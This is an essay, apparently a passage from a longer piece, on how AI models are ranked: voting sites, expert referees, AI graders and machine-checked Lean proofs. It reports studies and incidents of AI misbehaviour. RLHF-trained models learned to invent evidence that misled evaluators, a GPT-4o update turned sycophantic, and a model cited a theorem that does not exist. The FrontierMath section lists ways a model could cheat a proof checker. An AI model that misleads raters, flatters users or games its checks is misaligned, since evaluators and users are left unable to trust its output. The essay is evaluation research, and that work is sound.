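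Picking the best result inflates a score even if the variants are identical. Suppose a company enters 27 copies of one model and each gets 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Chance alone would give their ratings a standard deviation of about 11 points. The highest rating would be about 22 points too high on average, nearly the gap between first and tenth place today. With 10,000 votes each, it would be about 7 points too high. Real variants also differ, so the company may find one that voters really prefer.

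Singh and colleagues also objected that some companies got much more data from the site than others. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. They then trained a model on different mixtures of data and found that raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. An AI judge decides the winners on that benchmark, so the result shows that Arena data helps with Arena-like requests but doesn't directly show how many more human votes the model would win.

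Arena still lets every provider privately test several variants of a model. It argues that companies already do this internally, and that testing on its site lets the public influence which version they release. Since September 2025, however, a model tested under a codename gets a score marked "preliminary" until it has collected enough new votes after its release. This addresses scores that were high by luck, since the luck is unlikely to repeat in the new votes.

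Companies can still learn what voters like, because Arena shares conversations from private tests with the companies whose models are being tested. A company that tests many variants learns more this way. Arena also sells evaluations to the developers it ranks, so it matters that outsiders can check its work. It has published its ranking code and part of its data for this purpose.

Llama 4 showed how much a model tuned for voters can differ from the one the public receives. When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score that put the model second on LMArena, but the score belonged to an unreleased experimental version that Meta had customized to appeal to voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, promised to add the public version and changed its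 policies. Willison reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said on a podcast that the released version ranked lower because it lacked this tuning.

In November 2026, the released Maverick ranked 260th. Newer models account for much of that drop, but Maverick also ranked behind versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the spring of 2024, almost a year before its release. Arena's current rules for early releases require a company to confirm in writing that the model it enters is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

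The two versions of Maverick had different training, so their ranks don't show how much presentation alone affects votes. A Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine from a person, gives a cleaner comparison. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time, then say which was the person. Participants chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its instructions told it to adopt a humanlike persona, and 36% of the time without those instructions. They were judging which partner seemed human, not which was smarter, but a few paragraphs of instructions changed their verdicts with no change in the model's capability. Arena lets companies choose the standing instructions for the models they enter.

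### Whether people notice wrong answers

To find out how often ordinary raters prefer or accept wrong answers, researchers need questions whose correct answers someone else has established. For *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 300 people without medical expertise to assess answers to health questions. Doctors on an online health platform had written some of the answers, and a language model had written the rest. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy.

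Participants rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers. They rated the inaccurate ones about as highly as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the advice, some of which was potentially harmful. Participants may have noticed some of the difference in accuracy, since only the accurate AI answers clearly beat the doctors'. But a ranking based on these ratings would place a model that gives poor medical advice about equal to a doctor. One possible reason is that doctors answering strangers online tend to be brief, in which case some of the AI's advantage may be style bias. Participants also rated answers individually, and they might have been more suspicious if they had seen two conflicting answers side by side.

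Training a model to win approval can make its mistakes harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people, or a program standing in for them, approve of. The model answered questions about long stories in one task and wrote computer programs in the other. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether an output was correct, and the researchers compared their decisions with the known answers.

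After the training, the models were more convincing but only about as accurate as before on both tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the stories and by 18 on the programs. On the stories, the models had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers. On programming, more of their faulty programs passed the tests that the human evaluators wrote. A ranking based on approval could therefore show progress even when accuracy had not improved.

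The models in that experiment were small and are now very old, and people with more than ten minutes would probably have caught more mistakes, so the figures are weak evidence of how often today's models mislead people. But a similar conflict between approval and quality appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering and too ready to agree with users. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training. In trials before the release, users seemed to like the new version, and their approval didn't reveal the fault. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

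### Where ordinary votes are good evidence

For some requests, the test is meant to measure the voter's own preference. If she asks for a wedding toast and prefers the second version, no expert can show that she is wrong about her preference. Arena's video ranking now works this way. Arena used to let strangers on its Discord server vote on a video, but it now accepts votes only from the person who wrote the request. Votes from requesters can guide a company that wants to sell a writing assistant, as long as its customers resemble the voters.

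An ordinary reader can also judge clarity. She can say whether an explanation of mortgages confused her, and may judge this better than a banker, who fills in missing steps without noticing. Her vote shows which explanation she could follow, but not whether its interest calculation is right.

Ordinary votes also reveal large differences in quality. According to Arena, the average rating of the top five models rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500 by early 2026. If the scale stayed constant, a model from the later group should beat one from the earlier group in about 95% of votes. Even if undecided voters split their votes evenly, at least 90% of voters would have to see some difference and choose the newer model to produce that result. The estimate relies on chains of comparisons through the models released in between. Better style probably accounts for some of the gap,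 but a gap this large is hard to explain by style alone. A 7-point lead at the top of the current list is much weaker evidence of a difference in quality.

How people respond to a model's work provides evidence that a vote between two replies can't. In June 2026, Arena launched a ranking for agents based on signals such as whether users download the files a model makes, ask it to try again or object to what it did. These signals also need careful design. Until the end of September, the score for responding to corrections measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that got everything right the first time earned no credit. Downloading a spreadsheet shows that a user wants it, but she may not have checked the formulas.

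## How well experts judge, and what it costs

If ordinary raters miss most of the mistakes that separate the leading models, experts have to rank them, because their training helps them notice more. An accountant, for example, would probably check the formulas in a spreadsheet. But experts often disagree with each other, and a careful verdict can take one of them hours.

### How much more experts see

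In 2023, Rein and colleagues compared experts with skilled non-experts on *GPQA*, a test of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had a doctorate in the subject, or were working towards one, wrote the questions, and other experts with the same training answered them. The non-experts had trained in a different subject. They could search the web freely and spent over half an hour per question on average. They got 34% right, compared with 65% for the experts. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

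Rein and colleagues wanted a large gap between experts and non-experts because they built the test for research on how people could supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves. They paid question writers a bonus when experts answered correctly and non-experts did not, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions in these subjects.

If each person either knew the answer or guessed, the experts knew (0.65 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 53%, of the answers, and the non-experts knew 12%. If those shares were detection rates, experts would need about 340 judgements to rank models A and B from the earlier example, and non-experts would need about 6,700, or about 20 times as many. The experts' real advantage could be smaller, since choosing between two answers is often easier than finding one.

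Leading models have since overtaken the experts' score on GPQA. Those experts would now often be marking answers they couldn't have produced, even in their own subject.

### Professionals comparing finished work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks from paid work instead of multiple-choice questions. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which cover 44 occupations. One task for accountants is to work out the profit and loss of a music tour. For each task, other people in the same occupation read the request and its files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, beat or tied with the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

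Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model produced three outputs for each of 220 tasks, and three people graded each output. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, about a year of full-time work for one person.

Experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time. That sounds low, but it is compatible with fairly reliable judges. Suppose every comparison has a right verdict, and each expert reaches it with probability p, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

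p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

which gives p ≈ 0.82. A majority of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time. This ignores ties, and independence is an optimistic assumption, because professionals can share a preference just as strangers on a voting site can.

Experts also seem to like good presentation. Claude did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 did especially well on following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Adding a prompt that told it to check its work and layouts and be less wordy raised its win rate by 5 percentage points, though some of that gain may have come from better accuracy. It is reasonable for an expert to mark down a badly laid-out slide deck, since her client would too. But a ranking by professionals, like one by ordinary voters, may differ from a ranking by accuracy.

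The graders may also have recognized some of the models by their style, because Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but didn't change the writing. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. A competitor's model came first, which is reassuring because OpenAI was testing its own products.

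### Mathematicians refereeing AI proofs

Experts should find mathematical proofs easier to judge than slide decks, because a proof either works or doesn't. The First Proof project has tested this three times. In February 2026, in *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions from their own research before publishing the answers. Scientific American reported that in the organizers' own trial, AI models wrote confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct.

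Anyone could then try the problems for a week, and some of their answers were much harder to judge. OpenAI posted ten attempts on 14 February and believed its proof for problem 2 was probably correct, according to its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). By 20 February, after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, it believed the proof was wrong. It thought at least five of the others had a high chance of being correct, and several more were still under review. The organizers hadn't planned any formal grading and found some of the solutions "nearly impossible to vet", Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*. They never officially verified the results, according to Castelvecchi's *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (2026).

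Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave ten new problems to four AI systems, which produced 39 solutions. The problems' contributors suggested specialists to referee the solutions, and after several rounds of invitations the editors had three for each problem. These 30 mathematicians met at Harvard for two days in June. Two or three of them read each solution without knowing which system had written it, and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or fit only for rejection.

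Some referees weren't sure how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to imagine another specialist repairing a gap. The revision was minor if the referee would trust the repair without checking it.

The referees caught mistakes that few other people would have noticed. Problem 5 was to determine whether a certain random process can settle into more than one long-run pattern. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof that it can't. At the step labeled as the key point, it cited a known theorem as if it held for every starting state, but the theorem allows exceptions. All three referees rejected the proof, and the editors remarked that the error would have been hard for a non-expert to isolate. On problem 4, the same model quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. All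 three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem.

Other verdicts were less clear. One solution to problem 8 relied on a "fact" with two citations, but one covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true, spent a long time looking for a proof, and debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject the solution. The editors rejected it. On problem 2, a referee flagged an unclear step that turned out to follow from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks.

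Thirty people spent two days on 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of specialist time per solution, not counting the editors' time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote its ten solutions for $117 in total. Abouzaid told Moskowitz that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Some correct proofs were so clumsy that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. The referees also complained that the systems explained routine steps at length and hurried over the hardest ones, where a referee most needs detail.

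Every question already had a human solution of at most eight pages, and the editors' reports show referees comparing the AI proofs with it. Referees would not have this advantage on an open problem. Two of the AI solutions tried to prove the opposite of the known answer, so the referees could reject them without finding the faulty step.

The project repeated the exercise in October 2026 with five systems and another 30 reviewers. The best system, an academic team's program called ProofCouncil that has several models work together, answered nine of the ten problems correctly, according to First Proof (2026). In June it had passed six, and the organizers thought it would probably have passed a seventh without a technical failure. GPT-6 Astra, used on its own, answered seven correctly and cost $36. The organizers now take points off for wrong answers, to encourage systems to give no answer instead.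 First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) also lists separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution, so a valid but badly written proof no longer gets the same grade as one with a small gap.

Between June and October, the cost of OpenAI's proofs fell by more than two thirds, while the checking still took 30 specialists two days. Ten problems are also too few to rank closely matched systems, however well the referees judge each proof. One of two equally good systems could easily solve two more problems than the other by luck.

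### What experts disagree about

In an experimental science, two experts can disagree about whether the evidence allows a verdict at all, whereas mathematicians at least agree on what would count as a proof. *HERA* (2026) reports on an AI agent that measures quantum devices. Two experts graded the same 212 items drawn from the agent's claims. The first judged 24 items unverifiable and the second judged 51 unverifiable, but they agreed on only 8 of these. The first expert marked 32 of the second's 51 as correct.

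The two experts gave the same grade on 65% of the 145 items that both were willing to grade. They agreed on 57% of the inferences, where the agent had interpreted something. Most of their disagreements were about partial credit, and one expert said "correct" and the other "wrong" on only nine items.

Teaching has less settled standards than physics. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models help people teach and learn English as a second language. The study recruited 221 practitioners from 45 countries, mostly professionals such as teachers and assessment specialists, but also some learners. They agreed 89.8% of the time on whether an answer met a given criterion. Yet their score on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.362, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

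Alpha is one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected from chance. If both figures describe the same verdicts, then

0.362 = 1 − 0.102/E

and E, the disagreement expected from chance, is about 0.16. So two people who ticked boxes at random would have agreed about 84% of the time, provided they passed about 91% of criteria. The practitioners agreed so often largely because nearly everything passed. Their agreement about which answers should fail was much weaker, and those are the verdicts that separate one model from another.

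Edgell and colleagues argue that such disagreement is informative because teachers have different ideas of good teaching. In another set of the practitioners' ratings, they found that 27% to 33% of the variation came from some raters being consistently stricter than others. This does little harm to a ranking if the same people grade every model, since a strict rater lowers all the scores, but it can distort the ranking if one model happens to get the stricter raters.

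The researchers used an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to score nine models on all 1,000 tasks. It matched the practitioners' majority verdict on 92.3% of the criteria they checked. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 85.5%, GPT 5.4 scored 84.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83.4%. Edgell and colleagues warn that judging errors might explain gaps this small. Those errors are much less likely to explain the weakest model's score of 50.7%.

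How researchers handle disagreement among experts also affects the result. First Proof's editors read the referees' reports and settle on one verdict. *RMA* (2026), which had at least three experts judge each answer to the February problems, counts an answer as correct only if all of them accept it and calls a split inconclusive. To test AI proof checkers on the June solutions, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) left out one error-ridden system and then kept only the proofs on which the referees agreed, which reduced 29 solutions to fewer than 20. This makes the answer key trustworthy, but if the excluded proofs were the hardest to judge, an AI checker will score higher on this test than it would on a fresh batch.

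### Mistakes in the answer key

When experts get an answer key wrong, the mistake affects every model tested. Even answers written as examples of good work may not satisfy other experts. In L2-Bench, practitioners who graded the expert reference answers passed them on only 80.9% of the criteria.

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of very hard questions written by specialists in many subjects. Its organizers kept only questions that leading models failed. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI tools for biology, reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. An AI agent that searches scientific papers did much of the review, and human experts checked a sample of its findings. The exam's organizers later arranged their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, in which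 experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The organizers also started a version of the exam that they can keep correcting.

Both estimates are high for a test written by specialists, partly because of how the organizers chose the questions. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong answer in the key, and the models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly. The organizers then keep the 20% of sound questions that the models fail, which is 19% of all submissions. They also keep nearly all the questions with a wrong answer in the key, because a model that answers one correctly appears to have failed. These flawed questions now make up about 5 of every 24 on the test, or 21%. If the models had answered 95% of the sound questions correctly, the flawed ones would make up about half of the test. People therefore have to check the key of such a test more carefully when the models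 used to build it are better.

FrontierMath, whose problems come from professional mathematicians, had even more errors. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs it, published a revision in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Anyone who ranked two strong models by a gap of a few points on the old version was relying partly on faulty questions.

AI models can help find such errors, because people have a reason to recheck the key when a strong model disagrees with it. The models are less good at deciding which answer is right, so somebody who knows the subject still has to do that. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system that certified 105 answers to Humanity's Last Exam, of which 96 matched the key. The researchers gave the other nine to a panel of four AI judges and required three votes for a verdict. The panel couldn't reach one in at least three of the nine cases. In one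 of those, two judges backed the system's answer and two backed the key, and the vote was the same whether or not they knew which answer came from the key.

### Few people, many hours

The group of experts able to judge an answer can be very small. One referee of a solution to First Proof's problem 10, on a branch of algebra used in quantum theory, wrote that only a limited number of specialists could understand the solution as written. The referee estimated that one of these specialists would need two days to a week to fix it. On problem 2, several systems had closely followed a recent paper without properly crediting it, and one of the referees who complained was evidently the paper's author. RMA's instructions let experts decline problems outside their field, even though all the problems were in mathematics.

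The people best placed to judge an answer to a new research question are often those who have just answered it themselves. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote them to assess the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both attempts. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may prefer work that resembles their own. The method is also hard to repeat at scale, since each question has only one set of authors and stops being a fair test once their paper is public.

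Ranking two models takes the most expert time when they are close. Suppose experts prefer the better model in 52% of comparisons. By the earlier formula for the margin of error, showing that this lead isn't luck takes about 2,400 comparisons. If each one takes an hour, as in GDPval, and an expert costs $100 an hour (an assumed rate), ranking the two models costs about $240,000, while a public voting site collects the same number of votes for almost nothing. The result would also soon be out of date as new models are released.

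The organizations most willing to pay are often the ones whose models are being judged. OpenAI ran GDPval. First Proof took unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies had systems in the October test. The organizers use this money to create problems and assess solutions, including modest research funding for referees, but none of it goes to the editors. They also required contributors of the June problems to promise not to work for AI companies from March to September, and they hid the systems' identities from the referees. These rules make it hard for a donor to influence a verdict on its own model. They protect less against a donor deciding not to fund the next round, and a project that needs 30 specialists at a time can't easily run without money.

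### Teaching a program the experts' standards

If experts are scarce and slow, a program that judges as they do would be very useful. OpenAI trained one for GDPval. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Under the same assumptions as before, the program is right about 75% of the time and an expert about 82%. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

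Other researchers have since replaced the experts with AI judges. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge models' work on GDPval tasks and checks it against two other AI judges. Each pair of judges agreed between 72% and 77% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other, but models can agree because they share the same blind spots. Checking for this requires expert verdicts, which *QEDBench* (2026) collected by having PhD-level experts grade AI proofs in university-level mathematics.

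A more careful approach is to find out how experts reach their verdicts and write that down for the program. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) did this for AI answers about the news. They work with Forum AI, a company that builds such graders, so they have an interest in the result. They interviewed senior experts about specific answers, turned the recurring reasons into written standards, and had other experts apply those standards. Then they adjusted an AI grader until it reproduced the second group's labels, and tested it on answers it hadn't seen.

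To score the quality of an answer's sources, the grader puts each source into one of six categories, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, and notes whether a government controls the outlet. A formula turns these labels into a score out of 100. For comparison, the researchers asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to invent and refine their own scoring method without expert help. In the table, ρ (Spearman's rank correlation) measures how well two orderings match, and κ (Cohen's kappa) measures agreement beyond chance. Both are 1 for a perfect match and 0 for one no better than chance.

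| Match with the experts | Grader with expert standards | Claude Code alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of individual sources (ρ) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Spotting bad sources (κ) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Order of whole answers (ρ) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error on whole answers (points out of 100) | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

The grader with expert standards did best on every measure, but the comparison favoured it. It had the experts' definitions, and the researchers had tuned it on sources the experts had labelled. The other two had neither the definitions nor any labels to indicate what the experts meant by a good source. A person without that information might also have rated a think tank's report as highly as a journal article. The results show that giving a grader the experts' standards helps, but not how much of the gain came from the experts' reasoning and how much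 from the definitions alone. Goldfarb and colleagues plan further tests of what the expert input contributed.

The grader also matches the experts much less closely on whole answers than on single sources. An answer's score is the average over its citations, and these averages probably vary less than the scores of single sources, so small errors can change the order of the answers. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.37 means that the grader puts two answers in the experts' order about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That could still be enough to rank two models over thousands of answers, provided the errors don't favour one of them.

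A model could easily do well on source quality while citing respected journals for claims the journals don't contain. First Proof's referees caught ChatGPT 5.5 Pro doing almost exactly this on problem 4, because they knew the literature and could look for the cited theorem.

Goldfarb and colleagues also tested a grader for political neutrality, and it matched the experts' agreed verdicts well. But when the experts judged which way a biased answer leaned, their agreement with each other (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65) was just below the researchers' minimum of 0.67, so a program trained on such labels has no more reliable standard to learn from.

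Once it works, a grader like this can mark answers far faster and more cheaply than its experts could. But Forum AI would have to recruit new experts and write new standards for every field. The grader also has the limits of the experts it learned from, so if a model finds a better method than they knew, the grader may mark it as a mistake under their written standards. The researchers have not yet validated a grader for factual accuracy, which would have to pick out the claims in an answer and check each one against evidence.

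## Outputs that a machine can check

A program can check some results directly, so the check isn't limited by what an expert can judge. This is the main counterargument to the claim that people can't rank models above their own level, and it is very strong for some kinds of output. If a program can confirm that an answer is right, the judge only has to count each model's right answers, without understanding them. She could do that for two models far more capable than any living mathematician.

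In the earlier example with models A and B, such a program would need only about 100 judgements to rank the models, and a friendlier tone couldn't make it rank the worse one first. Two of the argument's three premises fail for these outputs, because judging takes almost no skill and the judge has better evidence than her own reading of the work. She can still rank models that outperform everyone in the field.

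### How Lean checks a proof

The strictest checks of this kind are in mathematics. In Lean, people or models write both a statement and its proof as code. A complete example fits on one line:

`theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The word "swap" is just a name. The rest of the text before `:=` is the statement that a + b equals b + a for any natural numbers a and b. The text after `:=` is the proof, which applies the theorem `Nat.add_comm` from Lean's library to these two numbers.

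A small program called the kernel checks the proof. It looks up the statement of `Nat.add_comm`, substitutes a and b, and compares the result with the statement being proved. They match, so it accepts the proof. If the statement were a + b = b + b, it would reject the proof. The library theorem has its own proof, which the kernel has checked in the same way. Every Lean proof is built by steps like this from definitions and a few axioms.

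It doesn't matter whether the model finds its proof by guesswork or with buggy search programs, because the kernel checks the finished proof from scratch. People only have to trust the kernel and the software that runs it. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI concedes that Lean surely has bugs, but expects false proofs to get through extremely rarely.

The time the kernel takes to check a proof depends on the proof's length and how much calculation it contains, not on how clever it is. An idea that nobody had for fifty years takes no longer to check than a routine step of the same size. The kernel also catches the kinds of mistake that took specialists to find at First Proof. One AI proof there cited a theorem as if it had no exceptions. In Lean, a proof that uses a theorem has to show that the theorem's conditions hold, so the kernel would have rejected that step.

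### Translating proofs into Lean

Mathematicians write proofs in prose and leave out steps that readers can fill in, but a Lean proof must include every step. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture about distances between points with an 18-page proof. According to Epoch AI, the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that was missing from Lean's library.

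Hardly anyone would write that by hand, so researchers use AI to translate ordinary proofs into Lean. This process, called autoformalization, improved quickly during 2026. In January, the AI tool Aristotle translated a short proof by GPT-5.2 Pro and fixed some minor errors in it, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. Longer texts were still a problem. In May, Meta claimed in a paper to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, but Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the result as riddled with errors.

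By September, Anthropic had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Many AI agents worked for 11 days and produced about 13 million lines of code, and experts judged the translation sound. On 9 November, Anthropic announced that the same job now took 30 hours. That month, a startup called Axiom Math announced that it had formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages and had never been fully understood by any one person. Axiom reports finding 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process. Independent experts told Quanta Magazine that they were satisfied with Axiom's work.

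The proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture is the best example of how machine checking can help a judge. The conjecture is that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013, but the first version had problems, and the corrected argument ran to more than 500 pages. As of 10 November 2026, it has been formally verified. Someone who can't follow any of the argument can now be more confident in the result than a specialist could have been a year earlier.

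These are successes that people chose to announce, and most are translations of proofs that mathematicians already believed. They don't show how often autoformalization fails on new proofs written by AI models. Only about a third of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October came with formal proofs. A failed translation is also hard to interpret, because the proof may be wrong or the translator may have failed to formalize a correct proof. Even a successful translation is useful only if the Lean statement means the same as the original claim.

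### Which tasks are cheap to check

Formal proofs are one example of a wider class of tasks. In his 2025 essay, Wei gives five properties that make a task easy to verify:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking one takes a few seconds
- a program can check many at once
- the verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution
- the check can grade solutions on a scale, instead of only passing or failing them

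Wei points out that people can give a task these properties by preparing for it. Reading a stranger's code to see if it works is tedious, but once someone has written enough test cases, a program can run any number of solutions through them. If the tests cover what matters, an expert only has to write them once, and anyone can reuse them for later models. First Proof, by contrast, had to bring in 30 specialists again for its next round.

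For some tasks, no preparation helps much. In Wei's example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet is good for people would take years.

Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. His evidence is that most benchmarks have been easy to check and models have since solved them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he also says, it is hard for a benchmark to become popular if it is hard to check. But if he is even roughly right, models are strongest on the tasks where they are easiest to compare. A company can train its model against the same sort of check that a ranking uses, so the model that comes first on checkable tasks may not come first on tasks that are hard to check, such as writing business plans.

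Forecasts do well on most of Wei's list but badly on speed. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a bill will become law by June. In June, anyone can look up what happened. A common way to mark the forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Here the model scores 0.09 if the bill passes and 0.49 if it fails, and lower is better. If the true probability is q and the model states p, its expected score is

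q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term is the same for every forecaster. The other term is smallest when p equals q, so a model can't improve its score on average by overstating its confidence. The answers can't leak into its training data, because nobody knows them when the forecast is made.

Ranking two models this way takes many forecasts. Suppose every event is a coin toss, and one model always forecasts a 50% chance while the other always forecasts 60%. The first scores 0.25 every time, and the second scores either 0.16 or 0.36, for an average of 0.26. The expected gap of 0.01 exceeds the margin of error only after about 380 independent questions. If the questions take a year to resolve, both models will probably be out of date by then.

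### Chess engines

In a game, the rules decide who won. Chess is the clearest case of people ranking players far above human level, since engines play each other and testers turn the results into ratings. In November 2026 the strongest engine, Stockfish, was rated about 3,650 for games at 40 moves in 15 minutes on the list kept by CCRL, a group that tests engines. In September 2026 FIDE (2026), the international chess federation, ranked a player with 2,653 points 64th in the world. Taken literally, a gap of about 1,000 points means odds of more than 300 to one in the engine's favor, but this figure is rough because engines earn their ratings against engines and people earn theirs against people.

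CCRL also has separate lists for variants in which the pieces start on shuffled squares. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives these ratings and error margins for five leading engines:

| Engine | Chess324 | Fischer Random |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 18 | 3,829 ± 5 | 4,093 ± 9 |
| Reckless 0.9.0 | 3,822 ± 5 | 4,101 ± 8 |
| PlentyChess 8.0.0 | 3,809 ± 5 | 4,076 ± 12 |
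| Torch v4 | 3,805 ± 5 | 4,081 ± 8 |
| pawnocchio 2.0.1 | 3,802 ± 5 | 4,080 ± 11 |

Each list has its own scale, so ratings can only be compared within a column. Stockfish leads one list and Reckless the other, but their margins of error overlap on both, even though each engine had played about 6,000 games or more. So even a check that never makes a mistake doesn't settle which of two very close competitors is better. It does make it easy to run many games. Banks, in *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)*, counts 808,907 games between 562 programs on an earlier version of the Fischer Random list, all run by two testers.

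The ratings also show progress that a spectator would probably miss. On the list of the Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish rose from 3,397 in February 2018 to 3,665 in January 2026 in games with the longest thinking time. By the Elo formula, the new version should take about 82% of the points against the old one. Both would beat any human, and Goedecke expected an observer to see a plateau in that situation, but the ratings show steady gains, though smaller ones in recent years. The gains may have shrunk because very strong engines draw most of their games, which would mean that chess is becoming less able to show differences in their strength.

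Chess has lasted so long as a test because an engine's opponents improve along with it, whereas the questions on a fixed benchmark never get harder. Most of what language models do, such as writing legal opinions, has no equivalent of a chess match.

### Unsolved problems as a test

Unsolved mathematical problems can provide a test hard enough for the leading models. Epoch AI has a set of these whose solutions are objects, such as graphs, that a purpose-built program can test. But these programs aren't fully reliable. Epoch withdrew two problems in July 2026 because their programs could miss correct solutions, and *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that a mathematician has to confirm a solution before it counts in the main chart. Most unsolved problems also require a general proof, which no such program can test.

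*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Lean instead. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, posed many hundreds of problems, which Bloom catalogues on a website. From the 652 still open in August 2026, Bloom chose those he thought hardest and most interesting. Each also had to be a problem whose solution, if found by a person, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. This gave 68 conjectures, each written as a Lean statement. A model succeeds if it proves or disproves the conjecture.

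Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It works alone and offline, with mathematical software and 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

A model could try to cheat by proving an easier theorem that looks like the conjecture, changing a definition so that the conjecture becomes trivial, adding the conclusion as an axiom, or switching off the kernel's check on its own machine. Comparator, a program from the organization that develops Lean, guards against all of these. It takes only the text of the proof from the model's machine and requires the statement and every definition behind it to match Epoch's copy exactly. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms, then runs the whole proof through a clean copy of the kernel.

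People also have to check the Lean statements. Fifty came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. Epoch had AI write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. When it launched the test, Epoch said that its staff weren't Lean experts, that errors might remain and that it was looking for more reviewers.

Epoch tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Both of Astra's solutions passed Comparator.

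One of them, which cost $247, was a proof about prime numbers. It concerns the product you get by adding up every pair in a set of n different whole numbers and multiplying all the sums together. Astra proved that the smallest possible number of different primes dividing this product grows faster than the logarithm of n. The other solution, which cost $218, disproved a conjecture about colouring networks so that connected points never share a colour. The conjecture was that a network can need infinitely many colours however close its finite pieces are to needing only two. Astra showed that three colours are always enough if the pieces are close enough.

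### What a lead of two problems can establish

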